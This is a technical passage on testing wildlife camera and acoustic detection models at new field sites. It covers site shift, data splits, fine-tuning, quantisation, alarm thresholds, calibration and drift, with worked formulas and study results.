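The elephant sensor ZoionNET had a similar problem during development. Its big-cat class uses recordings of cheetahs, whose chirps look much like bird calls in a spectrogram. Vijay and colleagues found that the first model confused the two, so they added more bird recordings to the training data. Birds call all day at the edge of a forest, so even a low rate of confusion could cause many false alarms.

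A model that classifies camera images may name species that do not live at the site. In Fergus's test on African photographs, the recommended model labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos, although the test collections contained no giant pangolins or bongos. A project can reduce such errors by removing species that do not live in the area from the list of possible answers. It should keep any species whose arrival would matter, however unlikely, because otherwise the model could never identify it.

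### Learned backgrounds and random splits

A wildlife camera photographs the same trees for months. If most of its photographs show warthogs, a model can learn to associate those trees with warthogs, an association that is useless at another site. Alsini describes one system whose score rose from 57% to 95% when the researchers isolated the animal from the background before classifying it. Other researchers have pasted animals onto varied backgrounds during training, which makes the model rely more on the animal.

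Sound recordings have backgrounds too, including the recorder's own electrical noise. Hyer and colleagues suspect that networks trained at a single whale site had adapted to the constant system noise in those recordings. So they took 600 clear whale calls, removed the noise around them, and mixed them into recordings from eight marine sites around the United States. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the full-size network trained on these mixtures scored 0.915 at the familiar site, and an earlier network scored 0.898. In the Gulf of St. Lawrence, which supplied none of the training data, the scores were 0.957 and 0.853. The two networks differed in other ways, but the much larger gap at the new site suggests that the varied noise helped.

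The usual random split into training and test sets hides a model's reliance on the background. Suppose a camera overlooks a waterhole and 90% of its photographs show buffalo. A random split puts photographs from this camera in both sets, so a model that recognises only the waterhole and labels every photograph of it "buffalo" will be right about 90% of the camera's test photographs. At another waterhole, used mostly by zebra, it would usually be wrong. Bursts of photographs make the problem worse, because almost identical pictures of one animal can land in both sets.

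A split by site puts all the clips from one place in either the training set or the test set, as in the bat trigger test described earlier, so the model cannot raise its test score by recognising the place. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) compared six networks on photographs from Canadian parks. The best network correctly identified 95.6% of animals at locations represented in its training data. Alsini gives the corresponding figure for new locations as 68.7%.

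Many developers don't run this test. Of the 201 studies that Alsini reviewed, 61 evaluated their models only on a random split, and another 16 reported no figures on how well the model generalised. The share of studies that tested beyond their training data, 62% overall, has not risen since 2020.

The review also mentions an insect-trap detector that scored 96% on its original test set and 26% in the field, and attributes the drop to leakage between the training and test sets. The researchers removed near-duplicate pictures when they re-evaluated the detector, but the field site also had different insects, and plants grew into view. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

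A large drop in accuracy at a new site doesn't necessarily mean that the site is difficult. One model in the review had an accuracy of 96% in a temperate forest and 47% on the same type of camera in dry heathland, where it did no better than guessing. MegaDetector found animals at the heathland sites with 99% precision and 98% recall, so the animals were visible enough to detect. Its task is simpler, but it was also trained on photographs from many more places.

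Broad training reduces the average drop in performance but can leave some species with poor results. A European classifier with 26 classes scored 97.3% in validation and 93.6% on 213,059 photographs from new sites. At those sites it still missed a third of the squirrels, and nearly a third of its wolf detections were wrong. For a farmer who wants wolf alerts, the wolf figure is more useful than the average.

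### Clean clips and real soundscapes

Public sound libraries consist mostly of focal recordings, in which somebody has pointed a microphone at one animal. An unattended recorder instead captures a soundscape, with distant and overlapping animals, wind and traffic. Velasco-Montero, Solís-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AVISNet*, tested the same models on both. They trained small networks to recognise 336 bird species from Doñana National Park in Spain and reported the results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall:

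F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. In one soundscape collection, AVISNet had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.29, which gives an F1 of 0.39, below their simple average of 0.45. Velasco-Montero and colleagues calculate the measures for each species and then average them. In this *macro* average, a rare species counts as much as a common one.

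On focal recordings, the better version of AVISNet reached an F1 of 0.70. In the soundscapes, F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.39. The two results from Doñana itself, 0.29 and 0.33, are for lists of species in five-minute recordings, while the others are for individual vocalisations.

The choice of training clips probably accounts for some of this drop. A library recording usually has one label for the whole file, even if the bird sings for only a few seconds. To find those seconds, the team ran BirdNET and kept a three-second segment only if BirdNET gave the labelled species a score of at least 0.5. This removed silence but also many of the faint or overlapping calls that a recorder in a marsh would pick up, so AVISNet had few examples of them to learn from.

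The same filter made the first test easier. The larger AVISNet model had an F1 of 0.84 on held-out segments, most of which BirdNET had selected in this way. Its F1 fell to 0.70 on whole focal recordings, even though that figure leaves out the roughly 7% of files in which the model made no confident detection.

Clean training clips can't explain the whole loss. BirdNET's F1 fell from 0.79 on the focal recordings to about 0.5 in the soundscapes, so the soundscapes were difficult for a much larger model too. AVISNet also outputs only one species per window, so it must miss at least one when two species sing at once. Its soundscape scores may be slightly too high, since the team chose the thresholds that worked best on those same recordings.

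Velasco-Montero and colleagues argue that a recorder running continuously has many chances to detect a bird that sings all morning. This argument is reasonable for a species survey. In the Doñana recordings, AVISNet detected 65 of the 81 species present, compared with 55 for BirdNET. But the precision of AVISNet's species list was 0.43, so the list must have contained about 150 species, more than half of them wrong. Continuous recording also doesn't provide repeated chances to detect an event that happens once, such as a gunshot.

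Performance also drops in the field on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a clip contains a bird. Ayers, Jandali and colleagues trained a network to do this in *Challenges in Applying Audio Classification Models to Datasets Containing Crucial Biodiversity Information*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random clip with a bird scores higher than a random clip without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The network scored 95% on public clips and 65% on field recordings from the Peruvian Amazon. Training on artificially altered clips raised the field score to 77%.

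Zabidi and colleagues report an even steeper fall. A TinyChirp network that detected corn buntings with an AUC of 99.9% scored 55.7% on birds from Southeast Asia. The change of site explains only part of the fall, because the task also changed from recognising one species to recognising any of 1,677. The same design trained from scratch on Southeast Asian recordings reached 98.2%, so the network was large enough for the new task and the original failed because it had been trained on different sounds.

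### Camera models in three new countries

Fergus ran four models on all 31,131 photographs from outside the training data. The photographs came from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi. The recommended pipeline, DeepFaune-SSA, uses MegaDetector to find the animal, then passes a cropped picture to a regional classifier. SpeciesNet also works in two stages but covers the whole world. The two YOLO models find and name the animal in a single step.

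| Model | Photographs in which it found an animal | Species named correctly | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% | 0.902 |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% | 0.606 |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% | 0.617 |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% | 0.613 |

Both single-stage models missed the animal in about a quarter of the photographs. SpeciesNet usually found it but often gave only a broad label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. A broad label may be good enough for sorting photographs, but it won't set off an alert for buffalo.

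Fergus attributes the gap between DeepFaune-SSA and the YOLO models to their architecture, because he trained them on the same regional photographs. This is only partly convincing, because MegaDetector had already learned from millions of photographs in other projects, so the two-stage system as a whole had far more training data. The comparison shows which of these models a project should install, but it can't separate the benefit of using two stages from that of using a well-trained detector.

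Before this test, DeepFaune-SSA's classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.995 in validation. The macro-F1 of 0.902 on the new photographs is a closer comparison than the accuracy of 0.901, which is a different measure. The difference between the two macro-F1 scores still doesn't isolate the effect of new countries, because the validation score describes the classifier alone, working on animals that someone had already located.

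When Fergus ran the whole pipeline on held-out sites from the original collection, F1 was 0.916, so much of the apparent drop may have come from adding the detector. The 0.916 is probably too low, because many of the "false" detections were real animals that nobody had labelled. We therefore can't tell from these figures exactly how much of the loss was due to site shift.

Fergus split the original data by site, so no camera appeared in both training and validation. This removes one cause of inflated validation scores, but the sites still came from the same projects and may have shared equipment and labelling habits. A test on an entirely separate collection is stronger, and a test at the intended site is stronger still.

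The Kenyan site where an elephant alert opens a water valve runs YOLO26x, one of the models that missed about a quarter of the animals. Its recall for elephants may well be higher than its overall recall, because hyenas, porcupines and giraffes accounted for many of the misses. Fergus suggests the site could switch to the two-stage pipeline, which the software already supports.

### Fine-tuning with a few minutes of local sound

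Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a small set of new examples. In *Assessing a Domain-Adaptive Deployment Workflow for Selective Audio Recording*, Azziz, Lema and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a penguin-call detector. They trained a base model on about 20 hours of one-second clips, half with penguins and half without, mostly from public libraries. They then collected 17 minutes of sound from a gentoo penguin colony in the Falkland Islands and 14 minutes from one in Antarctica.

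The base model was fine-tuned on a random 30% of each colony's clips and tested on the rest, repeated over 20 different splits. In the Falklands, fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 88.6% and F1 from 74.7% to 89.9%. In Antarctica, it raised accuracy from 88.3% to 95.9% and F1 from 87.9% to 95.4%. Fine-tuning helped less in Antarctica because the base model's training data already included some recordings from the same area and type of recorder.

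Little local sound was needed. Azziz and colleagues report that 30 seconds gave at least 90% of the improvement from the full 30%, which was four or five minutes. However, the smallest share they describe testing, 5%, is 42 to 51 seconds, so "under a minute" may be more accurate. The gains levelled off after about two minutes in Antarctica, but the model was still improving at five minutes in the Falklands, so it is worth using more than the minimum at a site very unlike the training data.

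These gains may be somewhat inflated, because a random split within one colony can put neighbouring seconds of the same penguin's call into both the training and test sets. A separate test on 12 hours of continuous sound from the Falklands colony is more convincing, because it used a different type of recorder and applied the device's rule of starting to record after two positive clips in a row.

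| Model | Penguin sound recorded | Penguin sound missed | Other sound recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Fine-tuned | 5.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |

After fine-tuning, the model recorded about 76% of penguin sound, up from about 61%, and useless recording fell by almost half. But most of what it recorded was still not penguins, despite the 88.6% accuracy on the short clips. About half of those clips contained penguins, whereas penguin calls filled only about 1% of the 12 hours.

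Local examples also help camera-based classifiers. Alsini describes a system for identifying hibernating bats that scored above 96% at new sites where the camera was close to the bats and at a similar angle to the training pictures. With unusual camera positions, accuracy fell as low as 17.8%. Retraining the detector with 500 labelled examples from the new sites brought accuracy back above 95% at all six sites. Where possible, it would be simpler to install the camera in a position the model already handles.

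### Compressed models and real devices

Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers on a desktop computer and then convert it to 8-bit whole numbers so that it fits on a small device. This conversion, called *quantisation*, replaces each value x with:

q = round(x / s) + z

Here s is the step size and z shifts the range. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the step is about 0.008, and weights of 0.300 and 0.301 become the same number. The rounding errors are small, but they can change how the model classifies a clip whose scores for two species were already close.

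Alsini describes a camera classifier that had an accuracy of 96.1% before its developers adapted it to small hardware. Afterwards its macro-F1 was 0.7, and F1 for some rare classes was as low as 0.18. These figures are worrying for anyone monitoring a rare species, but they don't show a fall from 96% to 70%. Accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, so a model can have high accuracy and a mediocre F1 without any compression. The best network in Schneider and colleagues' study, for example, had an accuracy of 95.6% and an F1 of 0.794 on a desktop. To measure the effect of compression, a developer has to calculate the same score for each class before and after.

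In another example from the review, developers removed parts of a detector to make it smaller, and its score for the chevrotain, a deer-like animal and the smallest species in the data, fell from 0.978 to 0.945.

Compressing the right whale detector to 8 bits barely changed its performance. When run every 0.1 seconds, the full model scored 0.915 on the combined measure of precision and recall, and the 8-bit version scored 0.914. The buoy runs the model only every 0.5 seconds to save computation, which lowered both scores to 0.904. Slower sampling reduced the score about ten times as much as compression did, although neither loss was large. The detector has only one class to recognise and had thousands of training examples for it, which may be why it did so much better than the rare classes in the camera study.

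Compression can also shift a model's scores without making it worse at ranking clips. In the Gulf of St. Lawrence, the full model needed a threshold of 0.76 to give five false alarms an hour, while the buoy version needed 0.83. The different sampling rate may have caused part of this shift. Using the old threshold on the buoy would have produced more than five false alarms an hour. Zabidi and colleagues report that compression lowered DrongoNet's AUC by less than 0.12%, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal such a shift.

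Even a test of the 8-bit file on a desktop leaves out much of the device. The microphone and its housing change the sound, and the device often uses different code to turn it into a spectrogram. Hyer and colleagues' desktop version processes sound at 1,000 samples a second, while the buoy uses 8,000 with different settings that should produce an equivalent spectrogram. If a programming error made the spectrograms differ, the model would receive inputs unlike its training data, and no desktop test would reveal the error.

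Memory and speed also need checking. Zabidi and colleagues tested a network that took up only 98 kB of storage but needed more than 1,200 kB of working memory for their clips, while an AudioMoth has 32 kB. On the whale buoy, preparing and classifying a clip takes 200 of the 500 milliseconds available. DrongoNet's developers expect a clip to take about 480 milliseconds on an AudioMoth-type processor, but they extrapolated that figure from a faster board.

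### A field trial that leaves the classifier untested

A successful field trial can make the whole system seem to work even if nobody has measured the classifier's performance at the site. Vijay and colleagues took ZoionNET to the Melagiri hills in southern India, where they checked the sensor hardware and mobile connection, recorded and labelled local sound, and left a pilot device in a high-risk part of the forest. They also connected every step from the device to a text message. The trial showed that a device at the forest boundary could reach the mobile network and that alerts could arrive on a phone.

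The field trial did not show how well the sound models recognise animals in those hills. ZoionNET's high test accuracies were measured on public recordings, and the text messages that Vijay and colleagues present came from the vibration sensor, which bypasses the sound models. The test scores and the field trial could both be valid even if the device missed most of the elephants that called near it.

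The training data differ from the site in ways that are likely to cause errors. The model was trained on cheetah recordings, but the local big cats are leopards. Its elephant recordings are mostly trumpets and similar calls, so the device is unlikely to detect the deep rumbles that carry farthest. Vijay and colleagues acknowledge these problems and list a test set from the site among their next steps. They could easily start by running the models on the local sound they have already labelled. Even if it contains few elephants, they could use it to measure how often birds, monkeys and village noise cause false alarms.

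### A test procedure for a new site

The following procedure suits a sound recorder. For a camera, timed photographs can take the place of continuous sound.

1. Put the actual device, in its housing, at the intended position and record continuously for several days. Include the windiest and noisiest hours as well as the times when the target is active. Don't let the trigger or the classifier decide what to keep.

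2. Ask someone who knows the local animals to label a random sample of clips, along with every known event. Labelling only the clips that the model picked out would hide its misses. The labeller should note which events are faint and which sounds are easy to confuse with the target.

3. If real events are scarce, play recordings of them from measured distances in both quiet and noisy conditions. It is also possible to mix clean examples into the local background on a computer, as Hyer and colleagues did, which makes it easy to test many noise levels. Neither method fully reproduces a live animal, so report these results separately from those for real events.

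4. Run the model and look at its mistakes. If it misses mainly faint events, try a quieter position or place the recorders closer together. If one local species causes most of the false alarms, collect more examples of it for training. Misses of close, clear events suggest that the model has learned the wrong background or a different version of the call.

5. If the model needs fine-tuning, train it on some days and positions and keep others for testing. A random selection of clips would put parts of the same call or the same noisy hour on both sides. For a project with many sites, keep at least one site out of training altogether.

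6. Convert the model and feed identical sound files to the desktop and device versions. Compare the scores for every class, particularly the rare ones, and choose the threshold again using the device's scores. Then play some of the files through a loudspeaker to include the microphone and housing.

7. Carry out the final test on clips that nobody has used for training or for choosing the threshold. Report recall for each class with the number of events behind it, and the number of false alarms per day. As with the 12 gunshots fired from 100 metres, a perfect score proves less than it seems to: a device that detects all 30 events in a test could still have a true recall of about 90%. The uncertainty is greater if the 30 events came from one animal on one night.

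## Setting the alarm threshold when events are rare

Testing a model at its site gives its recall and false alarm rate at each score threshold. Precision also depends on how often events happen, so at the same threshold, 99% of a device's alarms can be correct in a test but only 10% at its site, where events are rarer.

### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose a device judges N clips. It correctly reports recall × prevalence × N clips. It also wrongly reports false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × N clips. Precision is the correct reports divided by all reports, and N cancels out:

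precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

At its looser threshold, the bat detector that Ciapponi and colleagues built had a recall of 87.2% and a false alarm rate of 3.9%. At the stricter one, the figures were 65.3% and 0.59%. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

| Share of clips with a bat | Precision, looser threshold | Precision, stricter threshold |
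|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 99% |
| 5.1% | 55% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The clips last 100 milliseconds, so a site where 0.1% of them contain a bat, as in the bottom row, still records 36 such clips every hour and isn't unusually quiet.

The detector was roughly nine times as precise as the Goertzel filters in a test where about 5% of clips contained a bat, but the ratio depends on how common bats are. With the same recalls and false alarm rates, the detector would be 1.5 times as precise as the filters if half the clips contained bats and about 54 times as precise if 0.1% did.

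The same effect appears in finance. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran a detector of sudden price moves over three sets of dates and checked the results against official calendars of economic announcements. Every detection was correct in the set where every date had an announcement, but only 18% were correct in the set where about 10% of dates had one. Averaging the precision from the two sets with many announcements gives an estimate of 95.5% for the set with few, whereas the formula gives 17.7%.

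They argue that recall and the false alarm rate carry over to new settings even though precision doesn't. Their data only partly support this, because recall fell from 90% in the first set to about 66% in the third, and the accurate prediction relied on the recall measured in each set. Outdoors, both rates can change. The right whale detector's false alarms varied several hundredfold between sites. *Large-scale bioacoustic detection using semantic segmentation* (2026) reports that a detector of fin whale calls in seabed recordings had 97% precision at 16 new stations, slightly better than the 94% in the original test. Its recall, however, fell from 80% to 33%, which someone who checked only the detections would not have noticed.

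### False alarms per hour

An hour of sound contains 36,000 clips of 100 milliseconds. If no bats fly past, the stricter threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.59% per clip, gives about 212 false alarms in that hour, and the looser one gives about 1,400. A model that judged three-second clips with the same 0.59% rate would give about seven. Reporting false alarms per hour is therefore more useful than reporting rates per clip, which are hard to compare between devices.

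Whether 212 false alarms an hour is acceptable depends on what each one triggers. Ciapponi and colleagues suggest that a detection could start a three- to five-second recording, with the network paused until it ends. If false alarms came at random, the device would listen for about 17 seconds on average before making a useless five-second recording. This would produce nearly 14 minutes of useless sound an hour, still much less than recording everything. If each false alarm sent a text message, 212 an hour would be intolerable, though a quiet site would probably have fewer.

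Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest false alarm rate that a project can accept:

false alarm rate = recall × prevalence × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − prevalence))

If recall stayed at 65.3%, reaching 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would require a false-positive rate of 0.0073%, or about one false alarm per 14,000 clips without an event. This is about one-eightieth of the bat detector's published rate. Raising the threshold that far would reduce recall, so the required false-positive rate is even lower.

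If the clips were independent, 70 minutes of bat-free sound without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate was at least this low. But neighbouring clips share the same wind and crickets, so the recordings should be spread over many nights.

### Recall per clip and recall per event

A bat's calls last 1 to 20 milliseconds, with gaps of 20 to more than 100 milliseconds between them while it searches for prey. A pass lasting one second therefore spreads over about ten clips, and the device needs to recognise only one. If its errors were independent and n clips contained calls, its recall for whole passes would be:

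recall per event = 1 − (1 − recall per clip)^n

With a recall of 65.3% per clip, the chance of detecting the bat in at least one of ten clips would be 99.997% if detections were independent. That estimate is far too optimistic, because all ten clips contain the same bat at roughly the same distance.

Suppose two-thirds of passes are close to the microphone and the device recognises 95% of their clips, while the other third are distant and it recognises only 5% of theirs. Average recall per clip is then 65%. Even if errors within each group were independent, the device would detect almost all of the close passes but only 40% of the distant ones, or 80% overall. The only way to find the true figure is to test the device on whole passes.

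Every second without a bat also contains ten chances of a false alarm. Before counting events, somebody has to decide which detections belong together. The Antarctic whale call detector described in *NAVE* (2026) smooths its scores over half a second, joins detections less than half a second apart, and discards any event shorter than half a second or longer than 30 seconds. A longer joining time would merge two calls into one event and change both precision and recall, so a published recall per event means little without these rules.

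The best threshold also depends on the period each count covers. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2025) compared BirdNET with two experts who had identified 23 species in 15.5 hours of recordings from one rooftop in Munich. The best threshold was 0.54 for a separate species list for each minute and 0.80 for a single list covering the whole study, although the best values of some other settings differed too. At the default threshold of 0.10, the single list included all 23 species and 70 others that the experts had not found.

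A longer period favours a higher threshold because a bird that sings every morning has many chances to produce a high score, while a single false detection can add a wrong species to the list. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* (2025) found the same pattern in 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 places. It recommends thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 for finding individual calls and about 0.5 for listing species.

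### Which error costs more

Researchers disagree about which error is more important for a small recorder to avoid. Ciapponi and colleagues give precision more weight because false alarms drain the battery and fill the memory card. Velasco-Montero and colleagues, like PolyChirp's developers, are more concerned about recall because a discarded event cannot be recovered, whereas software can remove a false alarm later.

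The F-beta score, a general form of the F1 score, expresses this choice as a number, β:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In the F-score, a β below 1 favours precision and a β above 1 favours recall. Ciapponi and colleagues used 0.5. With bats in about 5% of clips, their stricter threshold then scores 0.81 and the looser one 0.59. If β is 2, the looser threshold scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.69. The detector is the same in both comparisons, so the best threshold depends on how much weight precision gets relative to recall, and whoever chooses that weight has to justify it.

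The stricter threshold may save less energy than it seems to. Of the 10,000 clips in the test, it would record 391, and the looser one would record about 817. With either threshold, the device would leave more than 90% of the sound unrecorded, and the network would have to run on almost every clip. The looser threshold would catch about 112 more of the 513 bat clips. Ciapponi and colleagues have not yet measured how much the extra recording would shorten battery life in the field.

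Favouring precision makes sense for a long survey of common bats on one set of batteries, because there are plenty of passes and missing some does little harm. Recall should come first for gunshots and for any device that deletes what it rejects. But false alarms are easy to correct later only if somebody has time to sort the recordings, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, nine out of ten detections would be false even at the bat detector's stricter threshold. Sorting them later also doesn't help with live alerts, because the ranger has already made the trip.

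A device that both stores and sends data can use two thresholds. An elephant sensor might save every clip that scores above 0.3 but send a message only above 0.7, so that fewer false alarms wake the ranger. The saved clips keep a record of elephants that scored too low to trigger a message, and show which of them a lower alert threshold would have caught.

If the device knew the probability p that a clip contained an event, the costs would determine the alert threshold directly. Sending an alert is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), or in other words when:

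p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an elephant is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, the device should send an alert whenever p, the probability that an elephant is present, is above about 2%. In practice that ratio changes, because a farmer who has been woken by forty false alarms may ignore the next message. The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability, which a classifier's raw score usually isn't.

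### Turning scores into probabilities

*Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) describes BirdNET's scores, which look like probabilities, as unitless numbers whose relationship to accuracy differs between species.

One reason is that events are usually much more common in training data than outdoors. The bat detector was trained on equal numbers of bat and non-bat clips. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of a bat in that mixture, or odds of 9 to 1. At another site, the odds for the same score would be 9 × prevalence / (1 − prevalence), where prevalence is the fraction of clips that contain a bat. That gives a 32% chance of a bat if 5% of clips contain one, and less than 1% if 0.1% do.

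The right threshold also depends on the model's design, so a threshold set for one model should not be reused for another. AVISNet has to choose one species for each clip and tends to give its choice a high score. Velasco-Montero and colleagues therefore recommend AVISNet thresholds of about 0.90 for individual vocalisations and 0.95 for species lists, whereas they ran BirdNET at 0.30 and 0.50.

*Calibration* adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 80% of the clips with a score of 0.8 contain the event. The usual method, *Platt scaling*, fits a curve to clips that an expert has labelled:

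p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Here z is the model's output before it becomes a score between 0 and 1, a rescales z, and b shifts it. With a = 1 and b = 0, a standard sigmoid score is unchanged. If a is positive, clips of one species stay in the same order, so calibration helps in choosing a threshold but does not make the model better at separating events from noise.

Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, tested four models on eight collections of field recordings. For Perch, Google's bird-sound model, the average gap between the scores and how often the species was present ranged from 1.4 percentage points in one collection to 22.5 in another. Two of the models mostly scored too high, while Perch and the other model scored too low. Fitting a and b for each species to labels from the first ten minutes of each collection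 reduced the overall bias in nearly every case. However, scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low in this measure of bias, so a value near zero doesn't prove that every score is right.

Ten minutes of sound will seldom contain a rare event, and calibration from very few examples can be badly wrong. In *Beyond Discrimination*, Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to recordings from the northeastern United States in which 26% of species had fewer than 20 labelled examples. For rare species, the slope *a* often came out negative, which would mean that the bird was less likely to be present when the score was higher.

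As an alternative, Sajja and colleagues averaged a and b over 1,147 species from a worldwide collection, which required no local labels. This reduced Perch's calibration error from 0.61 to 0.22 in the American recordings and from 0.55 to 0.32 in the Australian ones. These errors are larger than those Schwinger and colleagues report, partly because Sajja and colleagues give every band of scores equal weight, so the many low-scoring clips don't dilute the errors among high-scoring ones. An average curve is a reasonable starting point for a rare species, but the remaining error is too large for a rule that depends on the difference between 2% and 10%.

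Once a and b are known, the output needed for a chosen probability P is:

z = (ln(P / (1 − P)) − b) / a

With invented values of a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, a 90% probability requires z = 3.0, which corresponds to an ordinary score of about 0.95. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this formula for reaching 90% precision. Strictly, the formula finds the score at which a single detection is 90% likely to be correct. Detections with higher scores are more likely to be correct, so the overall precision of detections above the threshold will exceed 90%. A project that needs only 90% precision overall could use a lower threshold and keep more events. The BirdNET Team's software tool *birdnet_calc_threshold* can calculate either kind of threshold from checked detections.

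A detection with a score close to 1 can still be wrong for reasons that no curve can correct. At a zoo in Abu Dhabi, Saeed and colleagues removed 466 BirdNET detections of tawny owls, some with scores as high as 0.999. Tawny owls don't live wild there, so the sounds probably came from captive animals or from something that wasn't a bird. A filter based on location caught these errors, but a higher threshold would not have removed the ones with the highest scores.

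### Different thresholds for different species

One threshold can be too low for one species and too high for another. At BirdNET's default of 0.10, Fairbairn and colleagues got 2,890 detections of European robins where experts had marked 527 vocalisations. For short-toed treecreepers, they got 1,037 detections where experts had marked 2,894. The two counts are not directly comparable because BirdNET counts three-second segments, but that can't explain errors in opposite directions. Related birds can also need different thresholds. In *Living Together, Singing Together*, a 90% chance of a correct identification required a score of 0.603 for the buff-breasted wren and 0.428 for the thrush-like wren.

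Fairbairn and colleagues cite work by Tseng and colleagues (2025) in which separate thresholds for each species kept an average of 70% of detections, while a universal threshold kept 17%. But *Aggregated time series features* (2024), which used 5,760 hours of sound from 60 sites, found that a strict universal threshold reached 90% precision for 48% of species, while separate thresholds based only on scores did so for 31%. Separate thresholds that also took into account the pattern of detections over time did so for 70%. The two studies' results are compatible because a universal threshold strict enough for the most confusing species can have high precision, but will also discard many good detections of the others.

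Setting a separate threshold for each species takes a lot of work, and Fairbairn and colleagues note that nobody has established whether such thresholds stay valid in other seasons, years or habitats. The work is clearly worthwhile for an alert about one or two species, but one fairly high threshold for all species, with some checking of the unusual ones, may be enough for a quick survey of a hundred.

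### Voting over consecutive clips

A device can also require several detections in a row before it raises an alarm. *Spectrogram-Based Joint Detection, Localization, and Classification of Events* (2026), a study of electrical signals in power grids, uses this rule to suppress isolated false alarms. If errors were independent, requiring two positive clips in a row would cut the bat detector's false alarms from 212 an hour to about one.

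The real reduction would be smaller, because a cricket that triggers a false detection in one clip will probably trigger another in the next. In *Lightweight Hopfield Neural Networks for Bioacoustic Detection and Call Monitoring*, Lomas, Gascoyne and colleagues (2025) required two consecutive one-second detections for a "grumble" from a zoo lemur. Precision was only 53%. It rose to 80%, with almost no loss of recall, when they gave the model an example of the noise of lemurs moving along the branch where the recorder was mounted. The two-detection rule had not removed those errors, probably because the movements often lasted longer than two seconds.

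Voting also causes weak events to be missed. In the invented example of close and distant bats, requiring two positive clips in a row would hardly affect detection of the close passes, but detection of the distant ones would fall from 40% to about 2%, and overall recall from 80% to 67%. A gap of more than 100 milliseconds between calls may also leave a whole clip empty and break a run. Requiring any two positive clips out of five would tolerate such gaps but allow more false alarms. For a gunshot that fits into a single clip, voting works only if the clips overlap enough for several to contain the shot.

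A voting rule can use a lower threshold for each clip because voting removes some of the extra false alarms that the lower threshold causes. A fair comparison therefore uses each rule's recall at the same number of false alarms per hour.

### A procedure for choosing and recording the threshold

1. Decide what counts as one event and how close together detections must be to belong to it. Ask the people who will receive the alerts how many false ones they can handle in a day.

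2. Estimate prevalence from continuous recordings at the site, including a quiet season if the device will run through one. Use the precision formula to work out whether the acceptable number of false alarms would also give acceptable precision.

3. Run the model on event-free sound from many different days, group neighbouring false alarms, and rank the groups by their highest score. If 100 hours are available and the limit is one false alarm every ten hours, start with a threshold just below the tenth-highest score. This works without calibration.

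4. Measure recall for whole events at that threshold, with separate figures for close and distant ones. If recall is too low, try voting, a better model or separate thresholds for saving and alerting. Don't quietly raise the number of false alarms that people agreed to.

5. If the alert rule depends on probabilities, calibrate the scores on local clips. Be wary of a curve based on fewer than about 20 real events, and reject any in which a higher score makes an event less likely.

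6. Check the result on new recordings. The developers of *NAVE* chose thresholds on two sites and tested them on a third, which is a good model for a project with several sites. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* estimated precision from 60 random detections of each species and recall from 50 random two-minute recordings. If 54 of 60 detections are correct, the true precision could still be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. For an event that happens once a day, 50 random two-minute recordings would contain an average of 0.07 events, so measuring recall would require known or staged events instead.

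7. Write down the threshold with the model version, clip length, overlap, voting and joining rules, and any calibration values. Add the test dates and sites, the number of events, the recall per event, the false alarms per hour and the prevalence. If the threshold later changes, record the date and the reason. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether a sudden increase in detections came from more elephants or from a lower threshold.

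## Noticing change and faults after installation

A threshold that suits a site in March can be wrong by August, because leaves grow, animals move away and microphones get wet. *Drift* means any such change after installation, whether in the surroundings, the events or the sensor. Site shift, by contrast, affects a device from its first day.

Rastikerdar and Guan (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps*, measured the fall in accuracy at three camera locations in the Serengeti. They trained a small classifier on photographs from 154 other locations and a few early ones from the location being tested. Between the first third and the last third of each location's photographs, accuracy fell from 81% to 52% at one location, from 88% to 64% at another, and from 68% to 59% at the third. Three cameras are too few to show the typical loss, and one of them had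 also shifted position. The figures don't separate the effects of vegetation, weather and the mix of species, which can all change over a season.

### What can change

The remedy depends on the cause. A new microphone won't help if a road has opened nearby, nor will retraining the model if the battery is flat.

| What changes | How it affects detection | Usual outward sign |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, such as weather, vegetation or machinery | Noise or leaves hide events, or new sounds and movements resemble them | Background noise or trigger counts change, often at neighbouring devices too |
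| How often events occur | Precision rises or falls although the model works as before | More or fewer detections against an ordinary background |
| The events themselves, such as a new species or call | The model has no label for them or learned from different examples | Wrong labels, middling scores or no detections |
| The sensor | Recordings become faint, noisy, blurred or wrongly dated | One device differs from its neighbours |

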